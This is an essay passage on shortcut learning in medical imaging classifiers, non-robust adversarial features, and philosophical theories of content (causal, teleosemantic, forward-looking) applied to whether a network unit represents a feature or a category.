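Researchers often call a model's use of misleading cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from people. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* reviews methods for dealing with it, drawing on 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024.

Medical systems increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network that its developers have trained on many images, often without diagnoses as labels. Other developers then reuse its activations for particular tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in these activations can spread to many tasks.

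A network trained without labels can learn to distinguish hospitals, and a classifier trained on its activations can then associate the hospital with the disease. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation in their network's activations than pneumonia did. They had trained that network with labels, so this is only indirect evidence about networks trained without them. Still, a method that preserves the largest differences between images could easily keep information about the hospital while losing signs of the disease.

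Li and colleagues found that non-robust features helped little without labels, but this offers limited reassurance about medical imaging. A metal token or an image with reversed light and dark is easy to see, and a network may well learn to represent it whatever its training task.

### Hidden causes and selective reporting

Researchers can compare groups of patients only if they know how to divide them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups for which a medical network fails don't always match the information developers have about patients. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about unrecorded properties of the image itself. For example, a hospital may record a patient's age and sex but not how the scanner's software sharpened the image.

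Grouping images by their activations, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did, can reveal cues that nobody thought to record. But training may discard differences that do not help predict the label. This method could therefore miss a scanner setting that lowers accuracy without being a shortcut, whereas the chest drain was easier to find because it predicted the label.

Editing an image, as in the marker swaps, deals with some of these problems. Researchers have also changed a cue on real patients. DeGrave describes a study in which researchers compared the outputs of an approved skin cancer detection system before and after they drew on patients' skin with surgical ink. The same patients appeared in both sets of pictures, so differences between patients could not explain the effect of the ink.

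Selective reporting makes it hard to know how common shortcuts are. DeGrave found that groups who had developed COVID-19 detectors published only one to three saliency maps each, too few to reveal a widespread problem. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning, only 7% of which reported details of performance errors. Shortcuts may also be over-reported, because a dramatic failure makes a better paper than an uneventful check. The published cases show that medical networks can rely on shortcuts, but we can't use them to estimate how many do.

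### A local cue and an unfamiliar one

How familiar a feature is to people is a poor guide to whether a network can safely use it. Any radiologist can recognise a chest drain, but a network that relies on drains misses untreated patients. No eye doctor was known to recognise the retinal pattern, but a network that uses it gets the right answer for most people.

Whether a feature keeps predicting a label depends on why the two occur together. A drain is in the image because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, so the connection disappears in undiagnosed patients. The hospital an X-ray comes from predicts pneumonia because of the patients that hospital receives and the way it labels their X-rays, and both can change. If the retinal pattern comes from a difference between men's and women's eyes, it should still predict sex in a new clinic. Nobody has established that this is the source,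 but it would explain the high accuracy better than differences between clinics do.

Whether a feature is a shortcut can depend on what the user wants to know. A network that detects a patient's sex from a chest X-ray may represent it correctly, but if a later layer uses sex to predict COVID-19, the prediction will fail wherever men and women are equally likely to be infected.

For the drain, researchers can test the category reading of a state by checking whether the lung has collapsed, and the feature reading by checking whether the image contains a drain. For the retina, they can test only the category reading, by checking the patient's sex. An AUC of 0.97 means that the network ranks about 3% of man-woman pairs the wrong way round. If a state meaning "female" is active for one of these men, it misrepresents him. If the state means some pattern in the retina, it may be accurate, but nobody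 can check without first describing the pattern and finding it without using the network.

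## Whether the features are real patterns or processing artefacts

On the feature reading, a state that responds to a pattern in the retina is accurate whenever that pattern is present. This assumes the pattern is in the photograph. If the network's processing created it, the photograph may contain nothing for the state to represent. The same doubt applies to the faint patterns behind many adversarial examples.

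The feature reading needs features that researchers could, at least in principle, identify without relying on the unit that responds to them. Ilyas and colleagues count any function that turns a picture into a number as a feature, and a defender of the feature reading could use this definition to argue that there is always something in the photograph. But every unit in a network computes such a function, so by this definition every unit detects a feature of its own and can never respond to it in error.

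### Patterns, noise and artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that researchers had considered only two explanations, either that the networks had picked up noise, meaning chance regularities in their training pictures, or that they had found real patterns in the data. He adds a third possibility, that some of the features are artefacts, which are systematic patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the position of a lens flare depends on both the light source and the lens, and there is no glowing disc in the scene where the flare appears.

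Noise can't be the general explanation, because networks trained on altered pictures learned to label ordinary ones. It may still explain alterations like Nakkiran's, from which new networks learned nothing useful. Artefacts are harder to rule out because they can be good predictors. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura. This was a jagged arc that spread across his field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day. The aura would have passed the usual test of a feature, which is whether it keeps predicting the label in new cases, even though there was no jagged arc in the forest.

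### How an artefact can predict and mislead

Suppose a train passes at 30 metres per second while its horn sounds a steady 400 vibrations per second. As the train approaches, each sound wave starts closer to the listener than the one before, so the waves arrive at about 439 per second. Once the train has passed, they arrive at about 368 per second. A listener who had never heard of this effect, called the Doppler effect, might think the horn had changed its note, but one who understood it could calculate the train's speed from the two notes.

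The air at the listener's ear does vibrate 439 times per second, so the listener's only mistake is attributing that note to the horn. Similarly, a lens flare is in the photograph but not in the scene. A network state would represent the flare correctly if it meant "bright disc in the picture", but would misrepresent it if it meant "bright disc in the scene". An artefact of the network's own processing may not even be in the picture.

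The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what might happen inside a network. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the sum of the first N waves is

S_N(x) = (4/π) · [ sin x + sin(3x)/3 + … + sin((2N−1)x)/(2N−1) ]

The sum overshoots just after each jump. With five waves it peaks at about 1.18, a tenth of the way along the flat stretch that follows. With 125 waves it still peaks at about 1.18, but only 1/250 of the way along. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it.

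The overshoot shows very reliably where the signal jumps, but it makes the jump look larger than it is. Buckner points out that whether this is a fault depends on how the curve is used. In a recording of the heart's electrical activity, an overshoot could help a doctor pick out the phases of each beat. But if an engineer used the same curve to set the voltage of a pacemaker, a sudden rise of 1 millivolt would look like a rise of about 1.09, and the error could be serious.

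If "artefact" means an unwanted product of processing, the overshoot is an artefact for the engineer but not for the doctor. It seems clearer to call it an artefact in both cases, because it arises in the same way, and to choose whether to remove it based on the purpose. A state driven by the overshoot would be accurate if it meant "the signal jumps here" and wrong if it meant "the signal is at 1.18", so knowing that a pattern is an artefact doesn't tell us whether a state misrepresents anything.

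Some networks produce artefacts. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures, and engineers traced these to the step size the programs used when enlarging an image. They could reduce the patterns by enlarging images differently. Buckner thinks the late layers of classifiers may well contain artefacts too, but he does not identify one.

### Patterns that people cannot see

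A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Most people have three kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, while many animals and a few people have four. Buckner gives the example of a bird whose plumage looks plain to most people but strikingly patterned to other birds, which may be why its mating display works. Biologists can confirm the contrast by measuring the light the feathers reflect, but for most non-robust features the only known detector is a network.

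People may also distrust these features because they seem contrived. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a contrived property called "grue". In Buckner's version, something is grue if it is green before time t or blue after it. If t is still in the future, every green emerald examined so far is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", although the two predict different colours after t.

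We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is established in our practices, which might be a historical accident. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped our sense of which things are alike, because tracking some properties helped our ancestors to survive. That gives us some reason to trust the features that seem natural to us.

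Buckner notes that Quine's answer gives us no reason to reject the others. Quine expected scientists to gradually discard our inborn sense of similarity as their fields matured. A feature that seems unnatural to people may therefore still support good predictions.

This answers one objection to non-robust features, but it does not show that they are reliable. Test pictures from one collection can't show that a feature will fail in another, just as emeralds examined before time t can't show that "grue" will fail afterwards.

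### Ensembles and containments

Buckner proposes sorting non-robust features into types, starting with two that Goh constructed. Goh studied features that are weighted sums of pixels, f(x) = a · x / s, where a is the list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a · x across the pictures. If an attacker can change a picture by a total of ε, then

robust usefulness = E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖ / s

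A feature's usefulness is how well it predicts the label on ordinary pictures, and its non-robustness is how much of that predictive power an attacker can remove. Goh split CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into basic patterns. The finer patterns were less robust but also less useful, and none was clearly both useful and non-robust, so he combined patterns to make features that were.

An ensemble adds up many fragile measurements that are almost useless individually. The average of 10,000 pixels in the earlier example is an ensemble.

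A containment mixes a robust, useful measurement with a fragile, useless one. Suppose that r measures something plainly visible and is +1 for trucks and −1 for frogs, while u measures a faint flicker that has nothing to do with the label and averages 0. The mixture

f = 0.5 · r + 0.5 · u

is useful, because y · f averages 0.5 when trucks are labelled +1 and frogs −1. But an attacker who can't change r and can shift u by 3 brings that average down to −1, so the mixture is non-robust. Everything useful in it comes from r, which would do better alone.

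Buckner suggests that science might keep ensembles, but he sees little reason to keep containments, because a better feature could always replace them. He describes ensembles as robust, though the ones Goh built are not. As Engstrom and colleagues argue, containments can't explain the shifted-label experiment, because the alterations would have changed only u and left r attached to the wrong label.

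Thousands of pixels might vary together because of an animal's fur or because of the camera, so calling a feature an ensemble does not explain where it came from. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people can see, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than separate quirks of the data.

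To test this, they trained a network on altered pictures with shifted labels, so that only non-robust features could help it. They then tested it on pictures rebuilt from the activations of an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features were supposed to be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have done no better than chance, and probably worse, because it had learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. It was right 22% to 24% of the time on nine groups of ImageNet pictures, where guessing would give 11%, but only 11% to 14% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%.

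The ImageNet result is good evidence that some non-robust features belong to larger, visible patterns, though the rebuilding method removes other faint patterns only approximately. A state that responds to a trace of a dog's nose has a real part of the dog to represent.

### Comparing different networks

Buckner recommends detecting artefacts by triangulation, a method he takes from sociology. No survey method is fully reliable, so sociologists trust an answer more when several different methods lead to it. Similarly, researchers could train many kinds of network on the same data and check whether the same feature keeps appearing. The networks would have to differ in whatever produces the artefact, or they would all show it. Buckner acknowledges that researchers won't know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features.

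Adversarial examples give an indirect way to make the comparison. If an alteration made for one network also fools another, the two may be using the same feature. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 networks trained on ImageNet by calculating

similarity(A, B) = log( 100 · (p_AB + p_BA) / 2 )

Here p_AB is the share of pictures altered to fool network A that also fool network B, counting only pictures that both networks labelled correctly before the change. A small minimum value avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The basic type of network, such as convolutional network or transformer, influenced similarity most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as other basic components.

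These results suggest that a network's design affects which faint patterns it uses. Engstrom and colleagues had already written that some useful non-robust features might be learnable only by certain designs. But a pattern can be real even if only some networks detect it. Birds, for example, see real contrasts in feathers that people miss, because birds' eyes are built differently from ours.

Even networks of the same design only partly share these features. Springer and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 test pictures from the activations of one ordinary ResNet-50 and gave them to another, which labelled 58.3% correctly, far above the 10% expected from guessing. When they rebuilt the pictures from a slightly robust ResNet-50 instead, the figure rose to 79.9%, so robust features seem to recur more reliably.

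*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) also found more agreement after adversarial training, which made networks of different designs insensitive to many of the same differences between pictures. But in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found that as networks became more robust, their activations grew more alike on ImageNet but not consistently on CIFAR-10 or a smaller version of ImageNet. Their labels for ordinary pictures also agreed less often. Retraining only the last layer made the predictions more alike, so much of the disagreement came from how the networks used their activations.

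Requiring every real pattern to appear in every network would be too strict, as *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains, and some robust features would probably fail that test too. If two networks learn from separate parts of the same pictures, and each part contains its own predictive pattern, an alteration aimed at one network's pattern would not fool the other, though both patterns are real. The paper also constructs a dataset on which two networks with access to the same inputs are vulnerable to different small changes.

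Agreement between networks doesn't prove that the features are real patterns either. All 69 networks compared by Hwang and colleagues were trained on the same labelled dataset, so they may share artefacts of that kind of training. An alteration that fools one network can also fool another because both arrange their features in similar ways and have the same interference between them, as Stevinson and colleagues found in an artificial task.

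### Comparing different ways of training

Li and colleagues found that non-robust features that carry over between network designs do much worse when the training method changes. Non-robust features taken from networks trained without labels were also of little use under other methods.

This is only an apparent failure of Buckner's test, because triangulation requires different methods of answering the same question, and filling in missing patches is a different task from naming the animal. A fairer test would use very different methods to predict the same labels. The comparisons between network designs come closer to this, and the features partly pass. They are therefore unlikely to all be peculiar to single networks, but some could still be artefacts of learning from labels.

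Buckner also suggests testing whether scientists can use a feature to change something in the world. Taking medicine for the migraine aura would change nothing in the forest, which suggests that the aura was never part of it. If scientists could use a pattern found by a network to make a protein fold differently, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. He warns that this test may be too much to require in some sciences.

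The test is hard to apply to photographs because editing the pixels never changes the animal, whether the edit removes a faint pattern or a whole ear. Researchers would have to change the scene and photograph it again, as they did when they drew on patients' skin with surgical ink. To do this for a faint pattern, they would first need to know what in the scene produces it.

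## Theories that fix content by causes and by training

Knowing that grass in a photograph activates a state in an image classifier does not settle whether the state means "grass" or "cow". The simplest rule is that a state means whatever causes it. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (johnswentworth and Petersen, 2025), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, uses an old philosophical example to show why this rule fails. Someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. The cow has activated the state that horses normally activate, so by the simple rule the state means "horse, or cow at night". The animal is a cow at night, so under this rule the state is accurate and the person has made no mistake.

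This is the disjunction problem again. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave its best-known formulation in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, causal theories differ mainly in how they separate the causes that determine a state's content from those that don't.

### A unit that fires on grass

Suppose engineers train a network to tell cows from camels, using 500 photographs of each. Grass appears under 475 of the cows and 25 of the camels. One unit in the network fires exactly when the picture contains grass. Later, the network receives 500 new photographs of each animal, with half of the cows and half of the camels standing on grass.

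| | Training pictures | Later pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Firings with a cow on grass | 475 | 250 |
| Firings with a camel on grass | 25 | 250 |
| False firings if the unit means "cow" | 25 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| False firings if the unit means "grass" | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Cows that the unit misses if it means "cow" | 25 | 250 |

In training, 95% of the firings coincide with a cow and 100% with grass. In the later pictures, half of all firings are false on the category reading and none are false on the feature reading.

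Under the simple causal rule, the unit's content is "grass", since grass causes every firing. This seems to support the feature reading, but the rule makes error impossible for "grass" just as it does for "cow". If a camel on a green carpet made the unit fire, the content would become "grass or green carpet", and the firing would still be accurate. The feature reading therefore also needs a theory that allows for error.

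One suggestion, made by the philosopher Dennis Stampe in 1977, is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. A ring in a tree trunk means a year of growth, for example, even though a tree may fail to add one in a very bad year. This would deal with the cow at night, because people seldom confuse cows with horses in good light. It doesn't help with the camels, which may be standing on grass in daylight. We could call a camel on grass abnormal, but only if we had already decided that the unit's job is to detect cows.

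Fodor's own solution was to compare the causes. Foxes sometimes activate a person's "dog" state, but only because dogs activate it. If dogs stopped activating it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still activate it if foxes stopped. Fodor concluded that the state means "dog". In the network, cows and camels coincide with firings only because grass activates the unit, so on this theory the unit seems to mean "grass". But grass activates the unit only by producing a certain pattern of pixels. If all grass turned blue, it would no longer activate the unit, while the old pattern still would. The same reasoning therefore implies that the unit means "that pattern of pixels" instead of "grass".

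Adams and Aizawa raised another difficulty in 1994. An electrode in the brain could activate the "dog" state even if dogs never did, so the state would fail Fodor's test and might have no content. Researchers similarly intervene on a network when they set a unit's activation directly.

### Perfect and imperfect correlation

The philosopher Fred Dretske based content on what a state indicates while a system is learning. As Buckner (2021), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains, Dretske's early theory required a perfect correlation. A state N indicates F only if

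P(F | N) = 1

which means that F is present every time N is active. The state then represents whatever it indicated during learning. For the unit in the example,

P(grass | firing) = 500/500 = 1
P(cow | firing) = 475/500 = 0.95

so the unit means "grass". Its content stays the same after training, so if a green carpet makes it fire later, the firing is an error.

Buckner presents a dilemma for Dretske. The strict theory gives a state a definite content, but leaves implausibly little room for error, because the state can never be wrong during learning. Real learners make mistakes while they learn, and their surroundings rarely contain a perfect signal of anything interesting. Suppose the training pictures had included one extra camel, standing on a green carpet, and the unit had fired in response. Grass would then have been present for 500 of 501 firings, or 99.8%. "Grass" would no longer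 qualify as the content, but "grass or green carpet" would. A collection of a million photographs could contain hundreds of such exceptions.

The strict theory also gives no way to choose between two features that always occur together. If nobody had photographed a camel on grass, all 475 firings would have coincided with both a cow and grass, so each would have had a probability of 1.

Buckner adds that people continue to learn for decades, so there is no clear moment at which a state's content becomes fixed. This is less of a problem for an image classifier, because engineers usually stop training at a definite point and freeze the weights. But a related objection from Fodor still applies. Suppose a student finishes learning to recognise dogs, then sees a fox and takes it for a dog. Had the fox appeared just before the end of the training, it would have activated the same state, so it is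 unclear why we should say the student learned "dog" rather than "dog or fox". We could reply that the teacher meant the student to learn "dog", but then the teacher's intentions would determine the content, and Dretske wanted to explain content without assuming anything that already has it.

Dretske's later theory allows a weaker correlation, so there can be mistakes during training, such as the 25 camels on grass. When learning gives a state control over behaviour because the state indicates something useful, the state acquires the function of indicating that thing. But the unit correlates to some degree with cows, grass, farm animals and the colour green, and the theory has to determine which of these the unit represents.

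Buckner's example is a bird with an internal state that makes it peck. The state might indicate a housefly, a fly, prey, or a small, dark, moving speck, to different degrees. Learning through rewards depends only on how well each of these correlates with the reward, and they all correlate with it fairly well. Dretske himself recognised that, without a definite function, one can "always exonerate" a system of error by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

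Claims about content risk becoming impossible to test. Buckner points out that if an electron failed to attract a positive charge, physicists would doubt their theory of electrons rather than conclude that the electron had made a mistake. Yet when someone mistakes a wax apple for a real one, we don't doubt that the person's concept refers to apples. A defender of the category reading treats the camels on grass like the wax apple, and needs an independent reason for doing so.

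### What the toad's eye is for

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected the state, or the system around it, to do. These theories explain misrepresentation much as we explain malfunction in a heart. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because hearts spread through evolution by pumping. A damaged heart still has this function when it can't perform it.

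Dretske tested this idea against the example of ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria point towards magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment with little oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes how a person with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets have then misrepresented where the safe sediment is if their function is to indicate it, but they have made no error if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. The same question arises for the unit that fires on grass, whose function could be to indicate cows or to indicate grass.

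Dretske first responded that a state can represent the more distant thing only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. By this standard, a network in training might represent cows, because it could still learn to use horns or hides. A network with frozen weights would be more like the bacteria. Dretske later dropped this as a general requirement. The requirement would have ruled out content in the senses that animals are born with.

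The example philosophers have argued about most is that of toads and frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving objects. These objects are usually edible, and philosophers disagree about whether the state that triggers the snap means "small, dark, moving thing" or "food".

Karen Neander holds that the toad's visual state represents a visible feature of its prey. In her view, a sensory state represents whatever the visual system evolved to respond to by producing that state. The toad's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. A toad that snaps at something small, dark, moving and inedible therefore sees it correctly. Her theory still allows for error. A frog with damage to part of its brain will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, which are not small, dark, moving things.

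Neander also explains why the state doesn't represent the light that enters the eye. The toad's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, not the reverse. If the same holds for the network, the unit means "grass" and not "that pattern of pixels", which avoids the problem with Fodor's theory. The unit can't mean "cow", because it responds the same way when a camel replaces the cow on the same grass. By the same reasoning, a unit that responds to elephant skin would represent a grey, wrinkled surface.

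Ruth Millikan holds that the toad's signal represents food. She determines a signal's content by asking what has to be true for the systems that use it to do their job in the way that made evolution keep them. The toad's tongue and muscles have the job of supplying food, and they succeeded in the past when the signal coincided with food. The signal only had to be right often enough to be useful.

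On this approach, the unit in the network seems to mean "cow". When it fires, later layers raise the score for "cow". In training, this helped with the 475 cows on grass and did harm with the 25 camels on grass. The presence of a cow can explain why using the unit worked in some of these pictures and not in others, but grass alone can't, because it was present in all of them.

Paul Pietroski invented a story to show what is wrong with Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things activate. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise or some red flowers. On the hill they are safe from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means "no snorf here". Yet if someone planted a red flag among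 the snorf, these kimu would walk over to it. They may never have seen a snorf, and Pietroski thinks their state obviously represents red.

Millikan accepts this consequence and replies that a state need not represent its cause. Otherwise no animal could represent something as food, since none can see that a thing is nutritious. This is a fair point about animals, but Neander and Peter Schulte object that her view fits badly with the science of vision, in which the brain represents an object's surface features before anything deeper.

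Others have tried to combine the two answers or avoid the choice. Nicholas Agar suggests that the frog's state means "small, dark, moving frog food". The equivalent for the network would be "cow on grass". The same firings would then be false as under "cow", but failing to fire at a cow on a beach would not count as a miss. Manolo Martínez suggests that the content is the natural kind that explains why the features occur together, which for the frog would be something like "fly". Others accept that the frog's state has no fully definite content. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that none of the existing theories solves the problem and proposes a version of teleosemantics based on explanation.

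### What gradient descent rewards

Evolution didn't shape image classifiers, so teleosemantics applies to them only if training counts as a kind of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that training counts as selection for language models. On that view, a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss during training. The argument also applies to image classifiers.

The comparison with evolution isn't exact. Mutations are random, and natural selection keeps the ones that help, whereas gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss and doesn't need competing variants. But Dretske and David Papineau allowed learning to create functions, and Justin Garson has argued that selection can occur without reproduction, as long as some things last longer than others. It would be odd to accept trial and error as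 a source of functions but reject gradient descent, which reaches the same result more directly.

In the example, we can calculate what training rewards. Let a be the unit's activation, which is 1 if there is grass and 0 otherwise. Let w be the weight from the unit to the score for "cow", and let y be +1 for pictures with the label "cow" and −1 for those with the label "camel". Ignoring everything else in the network, the simplest loss is the average of −y · w · a. Gradient descent then increases w at each step in proportion to

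average of y · a = (475 − 25) / 1000 = 0.45

For the later pictures, the average would be (250 − 250) / 1000 = 0, so training on them would give the unit no influence. The unit responds to grass, but training gave it influence because grass usually came with the label "cow".

Suppose another unit detects horns and fires for 300 of the cows and none of the camels. Its average is only 300/1000 = 0.30, so the loss strengthens the grass unit faster, even though the horn unit's firing is a more reliable sign of a cow.

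Training also adjusts how strongly the unit responds to grass in the first place. If a = u · g, where g is 1 when there is grass and u is the strength of the response, gradient descent increases u in proportion to

w × 0.45

The response to grass therefore grows only because later parts of the network use it to predict the label, which favours Millikan's approach. The 25 images of camels on grass also lower both w and u, so training treats the firings on those images differently from the firings on the 475 images with cows. The feature reading does not account for this difference.

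But the camel pictures may stop affecting the grass unit during training. A later layer might learn to detect humps and lower the "cow" score enough for the network to label those 25 camels correctly. With the usual losses, a picture has almost no further effect once the network labels it correctly with high confidence. The grass unit would still fire for camels on grass, and nothing in training would push it to stop. Training would have corrected how the network uses the unit without changing the unit's response to grass, which makes it harder to call those firings mistakes. Something like this may have happened in the Waterbirds network, which learned to label even the rare exceptions in its training pictures correctly.

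The category reading is much stronger for the output unit, which training fits to the label. But the loss rewards agreement with the label, whatever the image shows. If someone had mislabelled a camel as "cow", training would have raised the score for "cow". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues similarly that the states of a language model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and that further training with human annotations redirects them towards what people believe. On this argument, a classifier's output unit might mean "people would call this a cow".

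### Different contents for different units

The output unit and the grass unit can have different kinds of content. If the first means "cow" and the second means "grass", the classifier can falsely label a camel on grass "cow" while the grass unit is accurate, as in the earlier case of the elephant skin.

Researchers already describe animals in this way. Buckner cites a suggestion by Mark Rowlands that many disputes about content confuse the function of a part with the function of the whole animal. A cell in the visual cortex may have the function of detecting edges, while the animal as a whole uses its eyes to find food and shelter. Buckner likewise thinks that modest contents, close to appearances, look most promising for simple components, and that more ambitious contents suit sophisticated creatures that can detect their own errors. (His own theory builds on that ability.)

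We risk assigning units whatever contents remove the difficulty. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers some ways to limit the choice. On his theory, a system represents things when it reliably produces certain outcomes, when evolution, learning, survival or design explains why it does, and when its internal parts bear useful relations to the world. Shea also prefers correlations that explain the system's success directly, rather than through other correlations. In the network that only sorts cows from camels, the correlation with grass helps only because grass goes with cows. His preference therefore seems to favour "cow" as the content of the grass unit as well.

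The result may change if the network has many labels. Shea argues that a representation can have a more definite content when several systems use it. Suppose that a classifier with 1,000 labels uses the same grass unit to raise the scores for "cow", "sheep", "golf ball" and "lawn mower". None of these objects explains why the unit is useful for all four labels, but grass does. An inner unit that feeds many labels is therefore a better candidate for the feature reading than one that feeds only one label, even if both respond to the same pictures.

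### Why the past matters

All these theories make content depend partly on history, which some philosophers find hard to accept. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact copy of him. The copy would talk and act like Davidson, but it would have no evolutionary or personal past, so on standard teleosemantic theories its states would represent nothing. A similar case for networks would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained classifier's weights.

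Shea accepts that a simple system of this kind would have no content at first, though it would soon acquire some by learning. He supports this with two imaginary machines. Catcher reliably reaches out and catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly too far to the side, so that objects bounce off the edge of its hand. If both came into existence by chance, only what each machine tends to do would give us a reason to call a catch a success for Catcher and a failure for Misser. If someone damaged Catcher so that it behaved like Misser, we would want to say that it now fails, but we could say so only because of what it did before.

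If grass alone decides the label, the network was right about 950 of the 1,000 training pictures of cows and camels but is right about only 500 of the later ones. Judged only by what it now does reliably, it detects grass perfectly and makes no errors. Its training provides a reason to count the 500 wrong labels as failures.

Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one learned from the labels "cow" and "camel" and the other from "grass" and "no grass". Most of these theories have the odd implication that the networks' output units would have different contents because their training histories differ, although no test of the finished networks could tell them apart.

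These theories may also make some kinds of error impossible. Christopher Peacocke described a creature that reacts to a predator 30 feet away as if the predator were 20 feet away, and survives more often because it runs faster. The creature seems to misjudge the distance every time. Shea grants that his theory implies the creature's internal state means "30 feet", and so is accurate, if nothing else about its behaviour fixes the content. He replies that such examples usually assume some other behaviour that gives the state the meaning "20 feet", and that we have no reason to expect the problem in the simple systems he discusses.

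In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) argues that a good theory should allow for reliable misrepresentation, which she defines as "getting things wrong in the same way all the time". She had argued in 2013 that teleosemantics and similar theories can't allow for some kinds of it. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2014) replied that teleosemantics can accommodate most such cases and that failing to accommodate the rest is not a fault. Her 2016 paper responds to that defence.

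Teleosemantics is compatible with the regular errors that matter most for image classifiers. On the category reading, the unit is wrong about every camel on grass in the same way, and the 475 cows on grass explain why it still means "cow". It would be harder to explain the content of a state that was wrong about every picture in training. If all the animals labelled "wolf" had been huskies, it would be hard to find anything in the network's training, apart from the label, that made its state mean "wolf".

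### What the finished network cannot reveal

Researchers who study the inside of networks often look for a unit or direction that is active when a certain object is present and inactive when it isn't. johnswentworth and Petersen argue that this method can't identify errors. If a network sometimes mistakes cows at night for horses, its real "horse" direction will also be active for some cows. A researcher who looks only at correlations will conclude that this is not the "horse" direction or that it has several unrelated meanings, when it might have one meaning and sometimes be wrong.

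A researcher who had only the later pictures of cows and camels would record 250 firings with cows, 250 with camels and 500 with grass, and would naturally call the unit a grass unit. But a "cow" unit that had become unreliable because the backgrounds had changed would leave the same record. Landau and Keren make the related point that comparing the activations of different networks can show that the networks organise pictures in similar ways, but can't separate accurate representation from error or noise.

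johnswentworth and Petersen conclude that researchers need to examine the pressures that shaped a state in training, and ask what training optimised it to do as well as what it does now. They are careful about the theory behind this advice. They don't claim that teleosemantics is the right solution, only that it addresses misrepresentation and that methods based on correlation don't. One reader replied that a state is mistaken only if it leads to false predictions, whatever its history.

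Their negative point is convincing, and it applies to interventions too. The positive advice is harder to follow than it sounds. A researcher would need the training pictures, the labels and the loss, and ideally copies of the network from different stages of training. They could then establish that the unit fired for 475 cows and 25 camels, that grass was present every time, and that the camels lowered its weight. But Neander and Millikan could accept all this and still disagree about what the unit represents, just as they disagree about the toad without disputing how it evolved.

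## Theories that fix content by correction, use or human labels

Neander and Millikan both explain a state's content by its past, while Buckner explains it by the state's likely future. On his forward-looking theory, a state represents whatever the learner would come to track better by responding to its own errors.

When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so nothing in her past favours "cat" over "cat or tiger" as the content of the mental state behind her remark. But most children who make this mistake soon learn the difference, and the state then stops responding to tigers. He concludes that the state already meant "cat" at the zoo, so she was wrong about the tiger.

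More exactly, suppose a state N currently responds to a set of features F in an environment E. N's content is the property F+ that error correction makes N systematically likely to track better in E, if N changes at all. For the girl, F might be fur, whiskers and a tail, and F+ is the property of being a cat.

The theory would be circular if a learner had to know F+ to notice a mistake. Buckner answers that the learner only has to compare what it expected with what it observes. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When neither appears, the person can give more weight to quacking in future without being told what the object was. Changes that reduce such surprises tend to last.

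### Modest and ambitious content

Buckner calls a content such as "apple-looking" modest because it stays close to what the agent can reliably tell apart and is seldom wrong. "Apple" is more ambitious, since wax fruit can falsely activate a state with that content. The category reading gives a state more ambitious content than the feature reading does, but the difference is one of degree. Even a feature content such as "grass" is ambitious compared with "grass-like pattern", because a green carpet could make it false.

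To decide between possible contents for a representation, Buckner asks how the agent responds to repeated evidence of error. Frogs snap at pellets as well as flies, and Fodor remarked that they would go on doing so forever, whereas a person who swats at something that only looks like a fly can learn from the mistake. Buckner holds that if an agent would never correct an apparent error, we should revise the content we attribute to it, so he denies frogs the ambitious content "fly".

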